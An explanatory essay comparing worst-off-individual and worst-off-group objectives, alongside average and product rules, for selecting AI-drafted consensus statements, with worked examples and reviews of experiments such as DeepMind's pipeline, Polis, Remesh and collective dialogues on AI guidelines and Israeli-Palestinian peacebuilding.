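# Worst-Off Individual or Worst-Off Group: Two Egalitarian Objectives for Choosing Consensus Statements

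## How a group statement is chosen from predicted approval

A consensus statement is a short text setting out a position that the members of a divided group can all accept. Mediators and citizens' assemblies have long drafted these texts by hand. Large language models can now draft dozens in seconds, but the group will normally see only one or a few, so much of the difficulty has moved from writing drafts to choosing among them. Software can choose by predicting how much each participant would agree with each draft, then combining the predictions into one score per draft. A utilitarian rule picks the draft with the highest average predicted agreement. An egalitarian rule scores each draft by the predicted agreement of the participant, or the group of participants, that likes it least, and picks the draft with the highest score.

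The choice of rule affects people outside the group when developers use its results to steer AI systems. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that training a language model on human judgments involves aggregating preferences wherever the judges disagree. Writing a "constitution", the list of principles on which some developers train their models, also requires aggregation, because someone has to combine views about which principles to include. The pipeline in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses a jury of learned models, each representing an individual annotator's preferences. A statement that wins under one rule and loses under another may therefore become one of a model's principles, or part of its training data, and affect users who never took part.

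### From opinions to a winning statement

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, built a pipeline at DeepMind that shows the usual order of work:

1. Each participant in a small group writes a short paragraph on a question such as "should we lower the speed limit on roads?"
2. A language model takes in the question and the opinions and generates 16 candidate statements.
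3. A reward model, which is a trained model that outputs a score for a text, takes in the question, one participant's opinion and one candidate. Its output is that participant's predicted approval. With five participants and 16 candidates, this happens 80 times.
4. A welfare function, a formula that turns many people's scores into one, combines the five predictions for each candidate.
5. The participants see the candidate with the highest combined score and rate their agreement with it on a seven-point scale.

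On the speed-limit question, one participant was content with the higher limits but wanted some of the lower ones reduced and better enforced. A second wanted lower limits to cut pollution and road deaths, and a third thought the limits were mainly fine. The pipeline, which was maximising average predicted approval, returned a statement that called current limits appropriate and asked for stricter enforcement near schools. The statement did not adopt the second participant's call for lower limits, but it acknowledged their concerns in a final line about educating people on the effects of driving fast.

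Each participant rated their agreement with six candidate statements. The researchers turned those ratings into pairs, discarded pairs whose ratings were a point or less apart, and trained the reward model to predict which statement in a pair the participant had preferred, given what that participant had written. The welfare function is applied only afterwards, to re-rank finished candidates, so a designer can replace it without retraining anything. But it can only choose among the 16 drafts the language model has produced, even if none of them suits a dissenter.

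Predicting approval person by person, instead of fitting one reward model to everybody's choices at once, matters more than it may seem. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, give a small example. Half of a population values three options A, B and C at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half values them at 0, ½ and 1. In the pooled comparisons no option beats any other, so a single reward model cannot pick out B as the compromise. It may well return A or C, which leaves half the population with nothing. With a separate reward model for each half, the minimum and the product of the two rewards both select B, at ½ each. (The average still ties, at ½ for every option.)

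Other systems change individual steps of this process. On Polis and Remesh, two online deliberation platforms, participants vote on statements that other participants wrote. The Habermas Machine, DeepMind's successor to the 2022 system, converts predicted scores into rankings and runs a simulated election on them. Each system needs a rule to make the final selection, and Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, observe that nobody has precisely defined what it means for such a rule to find common ground.

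### A dial from the average to the minimum

Bakker and colleagues take their welfare function from a family that economists call isoelastic. Write $u_i$ for the predicted approval of participant $i$, let there be $n$ participants, and assume that all scores are positive. Then

$$W_\alpha=\left(\frac{u_1^{p}+u_2^{p}+\cdots+u_n^{p}}{n}\right)^{1/p},\qquad p=1-\alpha,$$

for every $\alpha$ from 0 upwards except 1. At $\alpha=1$ the exponent $1/p$ is undefined, and the geometric mean, which is the limit of the formula there, takes its place:

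$$W_1=\sqrt[n]{u_1\,u_2\cdots u_n}.$$

The parameter $\alpha$ is the degree of inequality aversion. A small gain to a participant with score $u$ counts in proportion to $u^{-\alpha}$, so when $\alpha$ is positive, gains count more for participants with lower scores. At $\alpha=0$, all gains count equally. At $\alpha=1$, a small gain to someone at 0.2 counts 4.5 times as much as the same gain to someone at 0.9, and at $\alpha=2$ it counts about 20 times as much.

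Three members of the family come up often. At $\alpha=0$ the formula is the mean, which gives the average objective. At $\alpha=1$ it ranks candidates by the product of the scores (the $n$th root does not change the order), which economists call Nash or Bernoulli–Nash welfare. As $\alpha$ goes to infinity it approaches the minimum score, which many authors call the egalitarian or Rawlsian objective, after the philosopher John Rawls. Conventions differ between papers. Zhong and colleagues use the exponent itself as the parameter, so their average is at 1, their product at 0 and their minimum at minus infinity.

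Recent papers use both the average and the minimum. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) scores a consensus by average net agreement over voters. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) scores a statement by how well it fits the participant it fits worst. Fit here means how probable the text is under a language model prompted for that participant.

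In an example with three participants, members of the family can rank the same two statements differently. Statement 1 has predicted approvals of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. Statement 2 has 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5.

| Rule | Statement 1 | Statement 2 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ($\alpha=0$) | 0.667 | 0.567 | Statement 1 |
| Product ($\alpha=1$) | 0.162 | 0.18 | Statement 2 |
| Minimum ($\alpha\to\infty$) | 0.2 | 0.5 | Statement 2 |

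Two participants like statement 1 a lot and the third does not, while all three are lukewarm about statement 2. The winner changes from statement 1 to statement 2 at an $\alpha$ of roughly 0.85, so a designer can get statement 2 without using anything close to the minimum. Statement 2 wins under both the product and the minimum, but statement 1 would win under the product if the third participant's approval of it were 0.23 instead of 0.2, and under the minimum only if that approval passed 0.5.

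### Comparing one participant's score with another's

All of these calculations compare one person's predicted approval with another's. Bakker and colleagues acknowledge that they assume, for simplicity, that preferences are cardinal (the sizes of the numbers are meaningful, not just their order) and comparable between participants.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes several kinds of comparison, including level and unit comparisons. A level comparison asks whether Ann is at least as well off under one option as Bob is under another. A unit comparison asks how large Ann's gain from switching options is relative to Bob's. Taking a minimum requires comparable levels, while taking a sum or an average requires comparable units. A rule between these two, such as the one at $\alpha=0.5$, requires both a common unit and a common zero.

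The three-person case shows what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose that the third participant's numbers sit on a private scale, so that adding a constant to both of them, or multiplying both by the same factor, leaves his or her preferences as they were:

| Third participant's scores for statements 1 and 2 | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.5 (as above) | Statement 1 | Statement 2 | Statement 2 |
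| 0.7 and 1.0 (0.5 added) | Statement 1 | Statement 1 | Statement 1 |
| 0.8 and 2.0 (multiplied by 4) | Statement 2 | Statement 2 | Statement 1 |

The shift changes which statement is chosen under the product and the minimum, and the stretch changes which is chosen under the average and the minimum. The third participant prefers statement 2 in every row.

A rule that makes no comparisons between people is subject to economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual preferences into a consistent collective ranking while also respecting unanimous preferences, ranking each pair of options only by people's preferences between those two, and preventing any one person from dictating the ranking. Amartya Sen later showed that the impossibility remains even if the rule also uses how strongly each person feels, as long as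 those strengths can't be compared between people.

For reward models, the assumption looks doubtful. The standard way to train one, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability that a person prefers statement $a$ to statement $b$ at $\sigma(r(a)-r(b))$, where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 5 to all of a person's scores would not change any predicted choice. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that with enough comparisons the learned reward converges to the true one, but only up to an additive constant. Zhong and colleagues fix the same constant for everyone and note that a different choice may lead to a different winner. Changing this shared constant can change the winner under the product, but not under the minimum or the average.

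The minimum is unreliable when the constant differs from person to person. If one participant's predictions are lower than everyone else's on every candidate, the rule always returns that participant's favourite statement, whatever the others think. The participant becomes a dictator in Arrow's sense because of an accidental difference in scale.

The DeepMind pipeline scored everyone with a single network, so the constants probably could not drift as freely as they could with a separate model for each person. The ratings also came from a scale with the same labels for everyone. But the training compared each person's ratings only with that person's other ratings, and nothing in it directly penalised an offset between people. People may also understand the same label differently. The Stanford entry calls a common meaning of the grades the key challenge for voting methods that ask people to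 grade the options. Treating predicted approval as a probability of agreeing, from 0 to 1, gives everyone the same minimum and maximum, but it provides little information about how much a person minds.

Economists are still looking for a better basis for comparing people's utilities. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) treats utilities as comparable when they can all be expressed in a common unit, and proves that a planner who meets Arrow-style conditions will then always maximise their sum. This gives some support to choosing a statement by its average predicted approval, but not much to choosing by the minimum.

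The data can also be too limited for an egalitarian rule. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that when each person compares only one pair of responses, a population that is indifferent between the two looks exactly like one split evenly between strong, opposite preferences. An egalitarian rule needs to distinguish these two populations. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the mix of preferences in the population.

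### What the minimum ranges over

The average requires only a list of the participants, each weighted equally. The minimum also requires a choice of whether to compare individuals or groups, which the formula does not specify. Zhong and colleagues take the minimum over "parties", each of which may be an individual or a stakeholder group, and their theory takes the list of parties as given.

Under the worst-off-individual objective, the designer chooses the statement whose lowest predicted approval by any single participant is highest. Under the worst-off-group objective, the designer first assigns each participant to exactly one group, then averages predicted approval within each group and chooses the statement whose lowest group average is highest.

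For the three participants from before, the group rule's result depends on how they are divided, even when their predicted approval stays the same. If each of them forms a group of one, the group rule is the same as the individual rule, and statement 2 wins by 0.5 to 0.2. If all three form a single group, the rule is the same as the average, and statement 1 wins. If the third participant shares a group with one of the other two, the statements tie at 0.55.

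Taking the minimum over individuals requires only that approval levels be comparable across people. Taking the minimum over groups also requires comparable units, because it averages approval within each group before comparing the groups. Averaging reduces the effect of an error in one person's scale. If the reward model scores one member of a group of ten too low by 0.5, the group's average falls by only 0.05. Averaging reduces the effect of a real objection in the same proportion, so a member whose approval drops from 0.9 to 0.2 lowers the average by only 0.07. The rule cannot distinguish a real objection from a scoring error.

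## Choosing for the least satisfied individual

Write $u_i(s)$ for participant $i$'s approval of statement $s$, and $S$ for the set of candidates. The worst-off-individual objective picks

$$s^*\in\arg\max_{s\in S}\ \min_{i}\ u_i(s).$$

This is the candidate whose lowest approval is highest, a rule that economists call maximin. In practice, each $u_i(s)$ is a prediction.

The maximin rule suits a text that goes out in the name of a whole group. If any candidate reaches a given level of approval with every participant, the maximin winner does too, because its lowest score is at least as high. This holds for every level, so the designer doesn't have to decide how much approval counts as accepting a statement. The average objective doesn't guarantee this. In the earlier three-person example, it chose a statement that one participant scored at only 0.2, although everybody scored the other at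 0.5 or more. Bakker and colleagues worry that someone could falsely present a generated consensus as unanimous and use it to justify actions that the minority never supported. This is harder to do with a statement whose lowest score is high.

The price is that a single participant can block a statement that everyone else wants, however many of them there are.

### A test with human raters

Bakker and colleagues ran what appears to be the first direct test of the rule on generated statements. They used the pipeline described earlier, with UK participants in groups of four or five, and re-ranked drafts from the same fine-tuned model separately by the average, product and minimum of predicted approval. They then calculated the same three measures from participants' actual ratings. If the re-ranking worked as intended, the statement with the highest predicted minimum should also have had the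 highest actual minimum, and likewise for the average and product.

None of the three rules showed the expected advantage. Three pairs of rules and three measures gave nine comparisons, and in eight of them the 95% confidence interval included chance. In the ninth, statements chosen by the average had a higher minimum rating than statements chosen by the minimum, which is the opposite of what was expected. This is weak evidence that the average is better for dissenters, because even if the rules were equivalent, nine independent comparisons would produce at least one interval that excludes chance 37% of the time.

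Bakker and colleagues think that choosing statements by average approval may already provide much of the benefit of choosing them by minimum approval. In their main evaluation, statements chosen by average predicted approval had higher minimum and mean ratings than all the baselines. In 41% of rounds where participants initially took different sides on a question, every member of the group agreed at least somewhat with one of these statements.

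This is plausible, but the baselines had no re-ranking step, so the evaluation can't show whether re-ranking helped dissenters in particular or improved the text in general. A clearer or more sensible statement would raise both the average and the minimum, and the re-ranked statements did also receive more "excellent quality" ratings.

Several features of the set-up would have made a difference hard to find. In about half of the rounds in the main evaluation, the group already agreed on the question. The drafts were probably also quite similar, since they all came from one model that had read the same opinions. Those drafts already reflected participants' opinions before any re-ranking: participants whose opinions the researchers had silently left out agreed with the result 0.47 points less than those whose opinions were included. Choosing the best of 16 drafts by average approval beat taking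 a single draft only about 60% of the time, so switching from one re-ranking rule to another would probably make an even smaller difference.

Prediction error may matter more than any of these. Bakker and colleagues checked how often the reward model could tell which of two statements a given person preferred. To use the minimum, it also has to tell which of five people likes a statement least, and neither its training nor that check covered comparisons between people. Too few comparisons per person, the problem that Halpern and colleagues describe, is a less likely culprit here, because each participant's six ratings gave up to 15 pairs. (They also report that asking people to pick the best of three responses, instead of the better of two, can reveal much more about a population's preferences, and that the time someone takes to choose carries information about how strongly they feel.)

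The three rules may still differ, because the appendix that reports the null result gives no sample size, and a small experiment could easily miss a difference of a few percentage points. The result also provides little evidence about larger groups, more polarised groups, or drafts that take opposing positions. But given this result, a designer who switches a similar pipeline to the minimum shouldn't assume that the least satisfied participant will be happier.

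### What outsiders think is fair

A more recent experiment, reported in *Consensus vs. Dissent* (Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile, 2026), avoids the prediction problem by applying the rules to complete ratings. The 284 participants saw the ratings that five fictitious group members had given ten restaurants, along with a restaurant recommended for the group. Each participant saw recommendations from only one rule and judged, on a scale from −3 to 3, whether the choice was fair to everyone, whether the members would agree on it and whether they would be satisfied.

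| Rule | Fairness | Agreement | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum of ratings | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Highest minimum rating ("least misery") | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Members choose in turn | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Rule picked for each group by a language model | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.68 |

The minimum scored below the sum on all three questions, but by at most 0.10 points, and individual answers had a standard deviation of around 1.5. The minimum again showed no visible advantage, this time with ratings that contained no error. However, the scenario supposed that the group had already visited each rule's top three restaurants, so people were judging each rule's fourth choice. They were also judging on behalf of others, and a disappointing dinner may be easier to tolerate than a political statement issued in one's name.

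The make-up of the group affected how well each rule did. For the four groups in which one member's tastes differed from everyone else's, the language model picked the sum twice and turn-taking twice. It never picked the minimum, although one might expect that rule to be most useful there. For the four groups split into two opposed camps, the model used a different rule each time, including the minimum once, and people rated its selections as significantly fairer than the sum's.

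### Writing for the minimum

Re-ranking can only help a dissenter if one of the finished drafts does. Carter Blair and Kate Larson, in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, apply the minimum earlier, while the model is still writing. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the possible statements form a tree, with a branch for each possible next token. Blair and Larson represent each participant by a "policy", which is a language model prompted with that participant's opinion. The policy $\pi_i$ gives a probability for every possible next token $a_t$. Participant $i$'s score for a whole statement is, up to a constant factor,

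$$U_i(s)=\sum_{t}\log \pi_i(a_t\mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1}),$$

and the aim is to find the path through the tree with the highest $\min_i U_i(s)$.

Their toy example has two participants, one who wants to "go solar" and one who wants to "go nuclear". The table gives the probability of each complete statement under the two policies. (Using probabilities instead of their logarithms doesn't change which minimum is highest.)

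| "We should..." | Solar | Nuclear | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| invest in clean energy with a diverse portfolio | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| go nuclear | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| invest in clean energy, with solar first | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| wait and see | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

This rule selects the diverse portfolio. The average and the product would select it too, so the example shows how the method works but not how the rules differ.

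A real tree is too large to search completely, so Blair and Larson try two shortcuts. Finite lookahead examines every continuation a few tokens ahead, commits to the first token of the best one, and repeats. Beam search keeps only a few of the best partial statements at each step. Looking ahead is meant to reduce hedging. If no single next token is agreeable to everyone, a system that considers one token at a time may pick a vague one. With lookahead, it can choose a contentious opening if a later qualification makes the whole phrase acceptable.

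They measure success by what they call egalitarian perplexity, which is a statement's highest perplexity under any participant's policy, so lower is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A value of 3 means that the text is about as hard to predict as a choice between three equally likely tokens at every step. The main experiment used three questions from the Habermas Machine's data, with Llama 3.1 8B as both writer and scorer. The appendix to the full version of the paper adds five questions for which Gemma 2 9B wrote the statements.

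| Method | Llama writes and scores | Gemma writes and scores | Gemma writes, Llama scores | Worst rank from GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.87 | 7.84 | 10.16 | 5.07 |
| Finite lookahead | 4.18 | 8.01 | 8.49 | 5.80 |
| Best of 4 drafts (5 with Gemma) | 6.35 | 9.75 | 7.67 | 5.33 |
| Best of 50 drafts | not run | 7.43 | 7.58 | 3.33 |
| Habermas Machine procedure with the same writer | 9.67 | 17.11 | 12.48 | 5.40 |

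The first column, where search appears clearly successful, reports scores based on the same probabilities that guided the search. (The original Habermas Machine's statements scored 15.69, though a different model had written them.) When Llama scored Gemma's statements, beam search did worse than taking the best of five drafts.

For the last column, GPT-4.1 ranked six methods on behalf of each participant. The column shows the worst rank each method received, averaged over questions and runs. If four participants ranked the methods at random, the average worst rank would be about 5.2. Neither search method did noticeably better than that, but taking the best of 50 drafts did. On this evidence, producing many drafts and choosing by the minimum works better than searching token by token.

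No one rated any of these statements, and a model's likelihood is a poor stand-in for approval. Text can be likely because it is conventional, even if the participant disagrees with it. Blair and Larson compared likelihoods with the ratings that 42 people had given to statements about abortion. The correlation rose as the model saw more of each person's written opinion, but Blair and Larson describe it as "somewhat low" even with the full text.

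A single run on opinions from 41 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, and the surrounding county suggests what the measure may reward. Beam search scored 3.29 with a list that would fit many American towns: housing, public transport, mental health, roads and inclusiveness. The Habermas Machine procedure scored 14.08 with a statement that mentioned traffic cameras, arts education and renters' rights.

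Blair and Larson also describe a lottery over statements, for groups that would accept a random draw. It maximises the product of the participants' expected scores and lies in the "core", which means that no coalition could use its proportional share of the probability to make one member better off without making another worse off. In a group of five, this guarantees each participant at least a fifth of the best expected score that any lottery could give them. Because the guarantee applies only to expected scores, the statement drawn may still suit someone very badly.

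### Prediction error in larger groups

Everything so far concerns groups of about five. In larger groups, prediction errors become a more serious problem for the minimum, because the outcome depends on a single score.

Suppose that all participants approve of a statement equally, and that the prediction errors are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. On average, the lowest prediction will then be 1.16 standard deviations below the true approval with five participants, 2.5 with 100, and 3.2 with 1,000. This lowers every candidate's minimum by about the same amount, so it doesn't change the winner by itself. But the errors also make real objections harder to identify. If one participant's true approval is two standard deviations below everyone else's, that participant has the lowest predicted score 79% of the time in a group of five, but only 32% of the time in a group of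 100. The rest of the time, the rule protects someone else, whose approval the model has underestimated.

Under the same assumptions, we can calculate the chance that each rule picks the better of two statements, A and B, in two simple cases. In the first, one participant's approval is two standard deviations lower for A than for B, and everyone else likes both equally. In the second, every participant prefers B by half a standard deviation.

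| Chance of choosing B | Minimum, 5 people | Average, 5 people | Minimum, 100 people | Average, 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person objects to A | 82% | 74% | 62% | 56% |
| Everyone mildly prefers B | 70% | 79% | 80% | over 99% |

The minimum is better than the average at detecting a lone objection in both group sizes, but with 100 people its accuracy is close to chance. When all 100 people share a mild preference, the average uses every prediction and almost always picks the better statement, while the minimum fails to pick it one time in five.

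The second row could also explain the odd result in DeepMind's experiment. If the drafts differed mainly in how good they were for everybody, choosing by the average would have found the better draft more often and so raised the real minimum too.

Prediction errors are probably larger for some people than for others. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, point out that a model may misread people who struggle to articulate their views, and that language models may be less accurate for people who write most naturally in non-standard English or another language. Participants with larger errors more often have the lowest predicted score, so the minimum gives the most weight to the least reliable predictions. Tessler and colleagues suggest accounting for the model's uncertainty instead of using a single best guess per person, and showing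 participants the predictions so that they can correct them. They also propose dividing a large group into tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then merging the results level by level. Each minimum would then be taken over a small group, but from the second level up the rule would compare tables rather than individuals.

Even perfect predictions would not remove the difficulty entirely, because the larger a group is, the more likely it is that someone in it will reject any given definite claim. Tessler and colleagues are concerned that optimising for endorsement in large groups could produce short, bland statements. The minimum seems especially prone to this, since one person's objection is enough to give a draft a low score.

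The minimum is also easy to manipulate. In the earlier three-person example, the first participant likes statement 1 at 0.9 and statement 2 at 0.6. Statement 2 wins under the minimum, but statement 1 would win if this participant claimed to like statement 2 at only 0.1. If two people with different favourites both claim to rate every other statement at zero, all the statements tie. The average is open to similar exaggeration, which is one reason Tessler and colleagues give for preferring the Habermas Machine's rankings to welfare functions.

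### Ties and the leximin rule

Ties also arise when everyone is honest. If participants can only vote yes or no, a statement's minimum is 1 when everyone approves and 0 otherwise, and in a large group nearly every statement will score 0. Even with finer scores, a statement that three people rate 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 has the same minimum as one they rate 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9.

The usual remedy is the leximin order, which *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* (2024) defines by sorting each option's scores from lowest to highest. The option with the higher lowest score wins. If the lowest scores are equal, leximin compares the second-lowest, and so on. It never picks a statement when another would be better for someone without being worse for anyone else.

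Breaking ties by the average would also achieve this, but the two methods can disagree. If one statement scores 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 and another scores 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, the average favours the first and leximin the second. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, argue for leximin in the related problem of training a classifier that is fair to several demographic groups. They see no reason to stop giving priority to the next worst-off group once the worst-off group is doing as well as possible. With yes-or-no votes the two methods agree, because both pick the statement with the most approvals.

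Predicted scores create the opposite problem. They usually run to many decimal places, so exact ties almost never occur and leximin gives the same answer as the plain minimum. For the second-lowest score to have any influence, the designer has to treat near-ties as ties. Suppose that differences of 0.015 or less don't count, and that two participants have these scores:

| Statement | Lower score | Higher score |
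|---|---|---|
| X | 0.500 | 0.60 |
| Y | 0.510 | 0.58 |
| Z | 0.520 | 0.56 |

X beats Y and Y beats Z on the higher score, but Z beats X on the lower score, so no statement beats both of the others. The designer can avoid this cycle by first keeping every statement whose lower score is within 0.015 of the best, and then comparing the higher scores. This removes X, and Y wins. But if Z's lower score had been 0.514 instead of 0.520, X would have stayed in and won. An error of 0.006 in Z's lower score therefore changes the winner, even though Z wins in neither case.

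The problem is general. According to *Lexicographic Optimization* (2024), the standard step-by-step method can end up far from the true optimum even if the error at each step is arbitrarily small. Diana and colleagues give an example with two classifiers and three groups. One classifier has error rates of 50%, 50% and 0%. The other has an error rate just over 50% for the first group, 0% for the second and 50% for the third. Under exact leximin, only the first classifier is acceptable, and its best-served group has no errors. If the designer tolerates even slightly more error for the worst-off group, an even mixture of the two becomes acceptable, and the best-served group's error rate rises from 0% to 25%.

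Diana and colleagues define approximate fairness in a way that avoids these jumps. They also restate leximin using sums, limiting the total of the $k$ highest error rates instead of the $k$th highest alone. For consensus statements, this would mean comparing the lowest score, then the sum of the two lowest, then the sum of the three lowest. After the first step, each comparison uses more than one person's prediction, so a single bad prediction counts for less.

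## Choosing for the least satisfied group

The worst-off-group objective also combines several people's predictions, by taking the minimum over group averages. Let $\mathcal{G}$ be a partition of the participants, and write

$$\bar u_g(s)=\frac{1}{|g|}\sum_{i\in g}u_i(s)$$

for the average approval of statement $s$ in group $g$. The rule picks

$$s^*\in\arg\max_{s\in S}\ \min_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\ \bar u_g(s).$$

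As in the three-person example, a single group gives the average objective, and groups of one give the worst-off-individual objective.

Between these extremes, splitting a group can never raise a statement's score, which is the lowest group average. A group's average is a weighted average of its parts' averages, so at least one part's average is no higher than the whole group's.

A statement's group score therefore always lies between its lowest individual approval and its overall average. But splitting groups may lower one statement's score more than another's, so a different partition can change the winner. Because splitting can lower scores, a figure such as "at least 70% in every group" is hard to interpret without knowing how many groups there were.

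When participants vote yes or no, a group's average is its approval rate. Scoring statements by the lowest group approval rate avoids most of the ties that such votes cause under the individual minimum.

A group's size has no effect on its influence. If one group has 90 members and another has 10, one changed vote moves the larger group's rate by about one percentage point and the smaller group's by ten. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, warn that a single very disadvantaged group can dominate a rule like this and worsen the result for everyone else. They use the median group instead when measuring how many people approve of none of the selected opinions, but keep the minimum when measuring consensus.

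### Lowest rate or product of rates

Remesh and Polis use different versions of the rule. The version used with Remesh ranks statements by their lowest approval rate in any of a set of groups that the organisers fix in advance. Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, call this "maximin diverse approval". Polis multiplies the rates of opinion groups, which it finds by clustering people who vote alike. As Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, define it, the group-informed consensus score is

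$$C(s)=\prod_{g\in\mathcal{G}}P(g,s),\qquad P(g,s)=\frac{1+A(g,s)}{2+N(g,s)},$$

where $N(g,s)$ is the number of votes that group $g$ cast on the statement and $A(g,s)$ is how many of them were "agree". The added 1 and 2 set the estimate to ½ when nobody has voted, and they matter little once a group has cast many votes.

The two versions can disagree:

| Approval rates in two groups | Minimum | Product |
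|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.65 and 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.42 |

The product is higher for the statement that half of one group doesn't support, because support in the other group is so high. The product and the minimum are the $\alpha=1$ and $\alpha\to\infty$ members of the family described earlier, with groups in place of individuals. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* describes the product as more likely to favour an option with 70–80% support in all groups than to let a couple of large groups have their way. That is a fair description of most cases, but with two groups, a statement with 100% support in one and 57% in the other still scores slightly higher than a statement with 75% in both (0.57 against 0.5625).

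A high product guarantees a high minimum, because no approval rate is above 1 and so the product can't be higher than the lowest rate. With many groups, though, the product can be low even when every rate is high. If 80% of each group approves, the product is 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five, so raw products aren't comparable between conversations with different numbers of groups.

In practice, the choice between the two versions may matter less than the choice of groups. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn et al., 2026) reports that the minimum closely tracked the product in a set of Polis conversations, each with two opinion groups.

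Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, use the minimum but find it too narrow, since it ignores the size of groups and depends entirely on the least agreeable one. They propose a weighted average that a designer can adjust. If $a_g$ is the approval rate in group $g$, $m$ is the lowest of these rates and $q_g$ is the group's share of the population, then

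$$R(s)=\frac{\sum_g w_g\,a_g}{\sum_g w_g},\qquad w_g=e^{-\lambda(a_g-m)}\,q_g^{\,\beta}.$$

Setting $\lambda=0$ and $\beta=1$ gives overall approval, and setting $\beta=0$ with a very large $\lambda$ gives the minimum. If the groups are the same size, the winner between the two statements in the table changes at a $\lambda$ of about 1.28.

However, the formula can rank a statement lower because a group likes it more. At $\lambda=10$, with two equal groups, a statement with rates of 0.6 and 0.5 scores 0.527, while one with rates of 0.9 and 0.5 scores only 0.507. The second statement loses because the formula gives so little weight to the group with the 0.9 rate. Neither the minimum nor the product has this problem.

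### Guidelines for AI assistants

As part of an OpenAI programme on democratic input, Konya, Schirch and their co-authors used the minimum to draft guidelines on how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. For each topic, 250 to 300 people selected to match the US population read about the issue, answered open questions and voted on some of each other's answers. A model predicted the votes they hadn't cast.

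The researchers took the answers with the highest minimum approval across demographic groups and used GPT-4 to turn them into 30 to 40 candidate clauses. The team picked 7 to 15 of these by hand. Experts then revised the draft, a second sample of the public commented on it, and about 1,000 more people voted on the final version. Each run took around two weeks and cost roughly $10,000.

A published screenshot from the vaccine topic lists eleven answers that all had 55% predicted approval overall. Across the seven age, religion and gender segments visible on the screen, their lowest approval ranged from 46% to 51%. Telling people to consult the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was at the bottom, because only 46% of people under 34 agreed. Four answers tied at the top:

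- stating only well-known facts from both sides
- setting out the arguments in the debate
- avoiding the topic altogether
- not taking the vaccine until proper human studies had been done

The minimum can distinguish between answers that the average can't. But it measures only how widely people accept an answer, and these four answers would lead to very different guidelines, which is presumably why the process needed experts.

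The final guidelines had the following support:

| Guidelines | Overall | Lowest segment | Where support was lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 75% | 70% | Women, Black people, non-religious people, and people with a high-school education or less |
| Wars and conflicts | 81% | 75% | Religious non-Christians |
| Vaccine information | 78% | 72% | Republicans |

The minimum is taken over 19 segments defined by age, gender, religion, race, education and party. The segments overlap, since each person belongs to six of them, but adding another segment still can't raise the minimum.

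Support of at least 70% in all 19 segments is a strong result, especially for vaccines, where 87% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans supported the guidelines. But it is weak evidence about the effect of the selection rule, because nobody ran the same process with answers chosen by overall approval, and the experts and the second sample changed the text after the rule was applied. Some of the gap between the overall and lowest figures is probably noise. The smallest segments had about 100 people, which gives a standard error of around four points, and the lowest of 19 noisy figures tends to be too low.

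### Joint statements by Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

A later project used the same measure with much more deeply divided groups. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes dialogues held from April to July 2024 with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society peacebuilders. The organisers first held three separate dialogues, for Jewish Israelis, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza. About 120 people from all three groups then took part in a joint dialogue.

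The organisers considered using two groups, Israelis and Palestinians, but thought this would risk marginalising Palestinian citizens of Israel, who may not fully identify with either. Making them a separate group meant a statement couldn't score well without their support. The organisers also expected unequal numbers from each side and didn't want to turn anyone away, so they needed a measure that didn't depend on turnout.

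They didn't rely on the minimum alone to select statements, however. When the list includes many demographic groups, a low prediction for one of them, which may be wrong, can eliminate a statement that bridges the main divide. So they also accepted statements that did well under the method behind Community Notes, the fact-checking feature on X. That method models person $p$'s vote on statement $s$ as

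$$\hat v(s,p)\approx\mu+i_p+i_s+f_p\cdot f_s.$$

The terms $f_p$ and $f_s$ are the positions of the person and the statement on the main line of disagreement. $i_s$ is the statement's remaining support after accounting for these positions. The organisers looked for statements with a high $i_s$ and an $f_s$ near zero.

A language model condensed the selected statements into a shorter set, and reviewers from each side checked the wording. Everyone then voted on every statement, so the final figures contain no predictions. The participants also ranked the statements, and the organisers gave each side equal weight in the combined ranking.

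| Demand to world leaders | Lowest group's agreement | Participants' ranking |
|---|---|---|
| An immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages | 92% | 1 |
| Recognise both sides' trauma | 90% | 2 |
| Create an international fund for a comprehensive solution | 93% | 3 |
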